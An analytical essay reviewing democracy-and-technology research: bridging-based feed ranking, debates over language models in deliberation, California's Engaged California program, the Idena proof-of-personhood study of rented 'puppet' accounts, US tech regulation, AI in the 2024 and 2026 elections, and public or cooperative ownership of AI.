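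The platform would start by identifying communities. Some would be groups people have joined, such as a religion or a profession, and others would be clusters of people with similar attitudes. Everyone would belong to several, and the overlap between two communities, such as Sikhs in Boston, would count as a community too. To become active, a community would need an administrator the platform accepts as legitimate and enough members who opt in. Members might also have to show that they are real people, for example through proof of personhood.

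Every post would carry a label showing where people accept it. A label might read "Americans agree on" for a post that bridges the country's divisions, or "Americans are debating" for a divisive one, with a link to the other side's best posts. A post could unite Republicans but divide the country, and a Republican user would see both facts. The distinction comes from the Hutchins Commission, which recommended in 1947 that the American press separate opinion from news that a whole society could agree on, and represent opinion fairly. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues call this fair representation "balancing".

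The ranking gives each post a score in each community, equal to the community's interest in the post multiplied by either how well the post bridges the community's main factions or how typical it is of one side, whichever is larger. A user's feed then adds up the scores from all the user's communities, giving more weight to those that matter more to the user and to those that have paid for it.

As written, this formula can rank an angry partisan post above one that bridges the two sides. Suppose a post has a bridging value of 0.8 and an interest value of 0.5, for a score of 0.40. A partisan post that is just as typical of its side (0.8) but more interesting (0.9) scores 0.72 and ranks higher. The platform would link it to posts from the other side, but the formula doesn't raise those posts if fewer people find them interesting. The design could therefore reproduce some of what its designers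 dislike about existing platforms. They present the formula as a simplification, and a rule that gave each side a fixed share of attention would probably fix this.

Users and communities would pay subscriptions to increase their weight in the ranking, or accept advertising instead. Advertisers could target a whole community with its administrator's consent, and part of the money would go to the people who make the posts. This would give the platform a reason to promote common ground, since communities would be paying for it. But attention is limited, so rich communities could buy more of it, leaving less for poor ones. The proposal includes subsidies for new and underserved communities, which would help if the platform were willing to pay for them.

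No one has tested the platform as a whole, and its designers say their model is too loose to prove anything about how it would behave. Some of the parts are in use. On X, Community Notes lets users add corrections to posts. Its algorithm estimates the political leaning of each rater and note, then favors notes that people rate more highly than the raters' politics would predict. Chooi and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found this approach reduces both engagement with misinformation and its spread. That is evidence for bridging, but choosing a correction for one post is a much smaller task than arranging everything a person sees. The paid weights and overlapping communities have not been built.

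### Should a language model settle disputes?

The most direct criticism comes from Seth Lazar, a member of the network, and his co-author Manuali. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) discusses Procaccia's work at length and argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. The main argument is that a democracy holds together partly because people who lose can see that the procedure was fair, and anyone can understand a majority vote. If a language model produces the outcome, the losing side can't inspect how it did so or rule out bias or tampering, and so would have little reason to accept the result.

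Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics lacks proposals, and suspect that popular machine-written statements may just be vague. They point out that a model which predicts people's views from a survey treats those views as fixed, whereas people who argue with each other sometimes change their minds. The experiments also took place in easy conditions, with little at stake and nobody trying to manipulate the model.

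Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument. They say 16% of people in the abortion pilot saw a significant divergence between the statements and the opinions behind them, but 15 of those 16 people rated their statement "well" or "very well". Their doubts about whether models can summarize long documents are probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since, but the argument about losers doesn't depend on how good the models are.

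*Generative Social Choice*, by Fish and colleagues, offers the best reply to the worry about opacity. It suggests that in important cases, participants should vote on each other's statements as well as on the model's slate. The group would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a violation of the fairness guarantee. Anyone could then check the slate by counting votes, without having to trust or understand the model. This answers much of the worry, but it doesn't show that people would accept a real loss, because a slate only describes opinions and nobody loses anything when a summary includes their opponents' view.

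So Lazar and Manuali seem right that a model's text shouldn't be binding, and the network's philosophy supports this. If autonomy requires a share in making decisions, as Allen thinks, a good prediction of how you would vote can't replace voting. Their case against using models to prepare the options before people vote is much weaker, and they partly accept this use. They think models could help governments summarize public comments once there are proper standards for it. They also welcome uses in informal public debate, such as ranking social media posts by broader social values, so they may disagree less with Weyl than with Procaccia. They would even keep Recursive Public, a project that built on Taiwan's methods to set priorities for AI policy, as long as its results aren't presented as settling anything.

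### Strangers and organized groups

Even if the models were completely transparent, Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, would still object to the picture of democracy behind much of this research. In that picture, individuals with no particular stake, often chosen at random, reason together for a while, and some mechanism combines their views. Farrell and Han think that people mostly get their political views from the groups they belong to, and that those groups compete for power. The losing groups keep taking part because they will face the winners again and might beat them next time, a reason that a temporary panel doesn't give them.

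One of their examples is the algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant in the United States. Doctors, patients and donor families argued over it for a decade. The result didn't fully satisfy everyone, but most could accept it, partly because dealing with each other for so long had given them some sense of common purpose. A system that summarized their opinions in an afternoon would not have built that sense of purpose.

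This accurately describes what the abortion pilot lacked, since its participants were strangers who never met and had nothing to bargain over. It fits *Prosocial Media* less well, because its communities would last, have leaders and control budgets, although they would compete for attention rather than power over laws. Organized groups can also use these tools themselves. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues describe how Takahiro Anno, an unknown candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, built his platform from citizens' contributions and won more than 150,000 votes in an ordinary election. Farrell and Han say they exaggerated the contrast to make it clearer. They accept that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition, and call the Habermas Machine "genuinely new".

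### California's program

California has made public deliberation more permanent, though not necessarily the machine-written kind. Its program, Engaged California, is an online platform for discussing state policy, modeled on Taiwan's efforts. In May 2026 the governor opened it to the whole state for the first time, with AI policy as the subject, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Residents would first describe how AI was affecting their work and communities. A smaller, representative group would hold live discussions later in the year, according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*.

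The 2026 law that the Allen Lab has written about is probably AB 2103. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), the bill as amended in April writes the program into law from January 1, 2027, and gives the legislature a part in choosing topics. It also requires reports and allows outside funding, with limits on how far funders can participate. A permanent program partly answers Farrell and Han's objection, because organized groups can learn to use it and return to it. The public only advises the government, as Lazar and Manuali would prefer, but this also lets officials ignore the recommendations.

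## What stands in the way of democratic control of technology?

An online vote is fair only if nobody can vote more than once under different names. Computer scientists call such fake identities "sybils", and proof of personhood is meant to keep them out. At the Research Workshop in June 2024, Puja Ohlhaver presented *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), a study of a cryptocurrency network called Idena from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena mostly kept sybils out, but a few operators still came to control a large share of the accounts.

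### How Idena checked for humans

Idena promised each verified person one account, one vote on the network's rules and an equal share of its new tokens. To stay verified, people had to pass a test every one to three weeks by solving six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed the same photographs, chosen by another participant, in two arrangements, only one of which told a story. During the study period, bots failed to create fake accounts by passing the test. Everyone took the test at the same moment, so almost nobody could hold more than one account, though a few unusually quick people may have managed two or three.

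The designers also expected people to try to sell their accounts. Anyone who has an account's private key controls the account. The key works like a password that nobody can reset. Idena locked 20% of everything an account earned, and anyone with the key could withdraw this money by closing the account. Accounts were therefore risky to buy, because a seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's payment, close the account and withdraw the locked money, leaving the buyer with nothing.

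In an early review, *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) judged that Idena "successfully provides a proof of personhood" and mainly wondered whether better AI could solve its puzzles. Paula Berman, one of the reviewers, later co-wrote the study of what went wrong with Idena.

### How puppeteers rented people

Idena's trouble came from people rather than AI. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, paid in local currency to take the tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues call such operators puppeteers. The operator controlled the keys and collected the rewards. Some recruits used altered software that hid the key from them, while others had the key but didn't know what it was for. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part. It is unclear whether the children were paid or thought it was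 a game.

As the crisis approached, an account earned between about $2 and $14 per round, though nobody knows how much of that went to the recruits. Even $2 would have covered a recruit's time at the wages the study estimates. Half an hour of work, a generous estimate of the time needed, cost about $1.09 at the median wage in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia. An operator who paid a Russian recruit that wage would keep about $0.90 of a $2 reward and almost $13 of a $14 one. With 500 accounts, the operator would keep roughly $450 to $6,500 per round, before other costs.

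The recruits could have kept the full reward by working alone, but they would have had to know how, keep a program called a node running on their own computers, maintain a stable connection and exchange the tokens for money. Some pools probably were a useful service to people who understood the arrangement and didn't want to do this work themselves.

Idena's users decided that they couldn't eliminate the pools, so in March 2021 they made pools official. Accounts could now join a pool openly, and the operator no longer needed their keys. This made pools easier to see but more profitable. Suppose a pool has *a* accounts, each account earns *r* and costs the operator *t* for the person's time, and running a node costs *n*. The operator's profit used to be *a*(*r* − *t* − *n*). Since a whole pool could now share one node, it became *a*(*r* − *t*) − *n*. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with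 more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while people on their own fell from 62% to 27%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every one, they found accounts making the same transaction at the same time or in quick succession, and money flowing to the operator, which suggested that operators still had people's keys. Payments between pools showed that some shared an owner, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. In May 2022, these entities controlled about 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards. The three largest had 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

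The evidence for shared keys is good, but it is less certain that all these people were puppets. Someone might knowingly hand over a key to a trusted manager. The study rules this out mostly because nobody advertised such a service and hardly anyone complained or went to court. But a recruit who got a fair sum in cash might have had nothing to complain about. The evidence is much firmer for about 14% of the network's accounts, whose operators admitted to paying people for the tests, than for the 40%.

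Mikhail Nikulin, one of the study's authors, founded Idena, which helps explain how the study could draw on the team's private messages. He and Berman hold Idena tokens and so have a financial interest in the project, but the findings reflect poorly on its original design.

### Human but not independent

Idena's puzzles showed that a human was at the keyboard for two minutes, but someone else could run the account the rest of the time. A better puzzle or an iris scan wouldn't have solved this, because the person taking the test was always real. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore distinguish between keeping out bots and keeping out people who act like bots because somebody else directs them.

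Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, argued that proof of personhood must protect people from coercion and bribery as well as prevent forged identities. The secret ballot helps deter bribery in ordinary elections because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. That protection is useless if the buyer has the voter's cryptographic key and casts the vote. Cryptographers have designed proofs that someone has full control of a key, but these can't show that the person is its rightful holder.

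The puppeteers ended up with very little voting power because the 2021 rules gave each pool a single vote, however many accounts it had. In May 2022, large pools had 61% of accounts but only about 2.4% of votes. People on their own had about 89% of votes and used them to change the network's rules. So the puppeteers captured the money more than the government of the network. But by limiting each pool to one vote, Idena gave up its principle of one person, one vote. A family of five that formed a pool had one vote between them, and the paid recruits had no say at all.

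Ohlhaver and colleagues would rather build systems around people's many social ties and give more weight to agreement among people who usually disagree. Idena offers some support for this, because counting a pool as one voter protected everyone else. But a system that discounts people who act alike would also discount trade union members who sincerely agree. It would also need data on who is connected to whom. The researchers reject surveillance and want people to reveal these ties voluntarily, but puppeteers have strong reasons to refuse.

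Idena's results may not generalize far, partly because it was an easy target in some ways. It paid in tokens that anyone could sell, it was open to people in countries with very low wages, and the known large pools were in places where it is hard to enforce a contract. A city that consults its residents without paying them would give puppeteers much less incentive. Idena was also small, with 15,778 accounts at its peak, so it is weak evidence of how common puppeteering would be elsewhere.

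In other ways, though, the stakes on Idena were unusually low. Worldcoin, a much larger project that scans people's irises, had signed up more than three million people by the end of 2023. Its founders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have talked about using it to make global democratic decisions and distribute a basic income funded by AI. Those would be worth far more than $14. People were already reportedly selling Worldcoin accounts, in one case allegedly for $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues suspect that if Worldcoin made sales harder, buyers would start renting people instead, as they did on Idena. This is plausible wherever an account is worth more than its owner's time.

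### Privacy can hide the puppeteers

The Ash Center's *AI and the Future of Privacy* has a video of the webinar with Bruce Schneier, Sarah Roth-Gaudette and Tobin South, then a doctoral student at MIT, but no written account. South's published work is directly relevant to Idena. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he and Nouran Soliman discuss a white paper they wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper proposes personhood credentials, which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing anything else about themselves.

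Sandy Pentland of MIT recommended something similar in the elections webinar. According to the Ash Center's summary, he pointed to Taiwan, where people can be anonymous on digital media even though someone has verified that they are human. He thought most of the infrastructure for this already exists.

These proposals would make it much harder to run thousands of fake accounts, and they avoid the main danger of a register of everyone's identity. But privacy also makes abuse harder to detect. Ohlhaver and colleagues could find the pools only because Idena's transactions were public. If a credential reveals only that its holder is human, a thousand rented credentials may look just like a thousand independent people.

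One possible answer is to rely on whoever issues the credentials. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) starts from credentials that trusted authorities issue to attest that a person is unique. A government that issued such credentials could outlaw renting them out, though it would still have to catch people doing it. Citizens would also have to trust the government not to refuse credentials to its opponents.

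### Why Congress didn't act

Governments could do more about technology companies by passing laws, without any new identity system. Sheila Jasanoff's workshop was about why the United States has mostly not done so. *Sovereigns and subjects in the digital age* (Jasanoff, 2025) begins with the hopes of the 1990s, when former Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Many people believed that a world without rulers would let everyone speak freely and form their own communities.

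According to Jasanoff's abstract in the Ash Center's announcement, people have largely lost control of their personal data on the internet, misinformation and extremism thrive, and a few "data oligarchs" hold the wealth without answering to the public. She blames legislators' unwillingness to restrain the most important engine of American economic growth. Her test case is Facebook. Critics made three strong arguments against the company, about privacy, about misinformation and hate speech, and about children's health and safety, but none won enough support for stronger public control.

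In 2018, members of Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2021, they heard from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who accused the company of hiding research on Instagram's harm to teenagers. Neither hearing led to a general federal privacy law or to broad new duties for companies toward children.

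Economic growth may not be the whole reason. The First Amendment makes it hard to regulate misinformation whatever legislators want, and the two parties disagree about what counts as misinformation. Privacy bills have repeatedly run into a dispute over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Europe has passed much stronger rules and has fewer large platforms to protect, which supports Jasanoff's explanation. But it also has different speech laws, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

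Laws passed or proposed since then give a mixed picture:

- **Children's safety.** The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. The argument clearly did win support, just not enough to produce a law.
- **Intimate images.** The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This is a real exception to Jasanoff's pattern, but a narrow one, and Meta, Facebook's owner, supported it.
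- **Foreign ownership.** In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Legislators could evidently move against a huge platform when it wasn't American.
- **Privacy.** A bipartisan federal proposal stalled in 2024, while about twenty states have passed general privacy laws of their own.

The TikTok law is probably the best evidence for Jasanoff's argument. Worries about data and manipulation had not led to comparable action against Facebook, but they were enough to produce a law once a foreign rival was involved. The state laws are evidence against any broader claim that Americans can't regulate technology, though they give people different rights depending on where they live.

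Politicians have also become more willing to campaign on the issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, but only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for regulation and compares races with individual ads, but the increase is too large to dismiss. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported a separate $4 million test of the issue in House races.

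The most common themes in Tech Oversight's sample of ads were the cost of living, data centers and corruption, although some ads were about protecting children. Jasanoff may therefore be right that her three arguments were too weak, but wrong if she thinks no argument could work. People notice an electricity bill more easily than a loss of privacy. The Congress elected in November 2026 will be a better test than the ads, since candidates can easily promise to stand up to technology companies before an election.

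Allison Stanger, who commented on Jasanoff's paper, has proposed with the technologist Jaron Lanier and Audrey Tang that Congress end and then renew Section 230, the 1996 law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. According to the Ash Center, the new version would protect human speech but not "algorithmic virality", the spread of a post by a platform's own software. An expiry date would add pressure for a decision, because companies would lose their protection if Congress did nothing. But Congress would first have to vote for the expiry date, and the unwillingness Jasanoff describes applies to that vote too.

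### What the elections panel expected

In May 2024, Danielle Allen told the elections webinar that the ability to produce misinformation "absolutely swamps" fact-checkers' ability to check it. She expected electoral systems around the world to face stress tests. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, was more worried about panic. He said that deepfakes were rare but news coverage could make them seem common, and that people might stop trusting what was real. He said that, as a rule, AI helps both good and bad actors do what they already wanted to do.

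Allen, Persily and Schneier reviewed the predictions at the end of the year. According to the Ash Center's summary, they agreed that most of the public's fears hadn't come true. The AI images that spread widely were largely satire. Several politicians had dismissed real but unflattering events as AI fakes, which is close to what Persily feared. Allen had suggested guarding against deepfakes by presuming that media is fictitious. The politicians' dismissals make that advice look risky, because voters who follow it are easier to fool with a false denial.

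Two of the three were reviewing their own forecasts. *Don't Panic Yet*, a separate review of the evidence, supports them, finding that older sources of influence mattered more than generative AI in 2024. One reason it gives is that mass persuasion is hard, whether a person or an AI writes the message.

By the 2026 midterms, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. The Ash Center describes a late-October field report by Allen Lab fellow Hillary Lehr on campaigns' uses of AI, policy issues and voters' own use of chatbots. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the AI-generated ads. Some showed opponents next to polarizing Democrats. A year earlier, Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had predicted that one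 side would use AI much more than the other.

This lopsided use qualifies Persily's rule, because a tool that could help everyone equally can still change an election if only one side uses it. But spending on ads doesn't show that the ads changed any votes, so the 2026 figures don't refute the finding about persuasion.

Chatbots may matter more than deepfakes in the long run. In a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, 15% of voters said they planned to ask chatbots for political information, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Campaigns have also started using chatbots to talk to voters. Bayar warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026) that these chatbots may give false information or make promises the candidate doesn't endorse. A rule against deepfakes wouldn't help with that, since the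 mistake would come from the candidate's own software.

### Who should own AI?

The network's conference in May 2024 was about who owns AI and who profits from it. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Conference on the Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* has a recording. The AshCast podcast *Introducing the Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* has Allen's opening remarks and short talks by Yochai Benkler and Sharon Block of Harvard and Noman Bashir of MIT. The Allen Lab later published a collection of essays, which the Ash Center summarizes.

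In one of the seminars, the physician Ajeet Singh argues that AI in health care often serves to extract more revenue at the expense of patients' health. His example is Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers a set amount for each older person they cover. An insurer keeps more of this money if it spends less on care, so if it uses software to help decide which treatments to approve, it has a reason to prefer a program that refuses more. Making the program more accurate wouldn't remove this incentive. However, insurers had the same incentive before AI, and the government could change how it pays them without changing who owns the software.

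Sarah Hubbard's essay on cooperatives explores a more direct remedy, in which members would own and govern AI systems. This fits the network's philosophy well, because members would share in decisions as well as profits. But training a leading model costs far more than most cooperatives could raise. Equal rights also may not be enough to keep members in control. Idena resembled a cooperative on paper, with equal votes and equal rewards, yet better-informed people took control of other members' shares.

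Public AI, the subject of an Allen Lab primer, would avoid the problem of raising money from members, and the Roadmap similarly calls for public computing power. Alex Pascal and Nathan Sanders argue that American states are the best places to start, because they can experiment with uses that directly benefit their residents. A state could run an openly available model on its own computers for public services without having to compete with the leading companies, and voters could punish officials who ran it badly. But the state would still depend on whoever had trained the model, so the public would have more control over how AI is used than over how it is made.

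Public ownership also leaves open what the government may do with the system. The lab's guide to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, describes how the office's staff gained access to data held by federal agencies. Public control of that data didn't by itself protect it from uses that citizens had never agreed to. The same could happen with a national AI system that stored people's questions. Running separate systems in the states would limit the damage, since no single administration would control them all.
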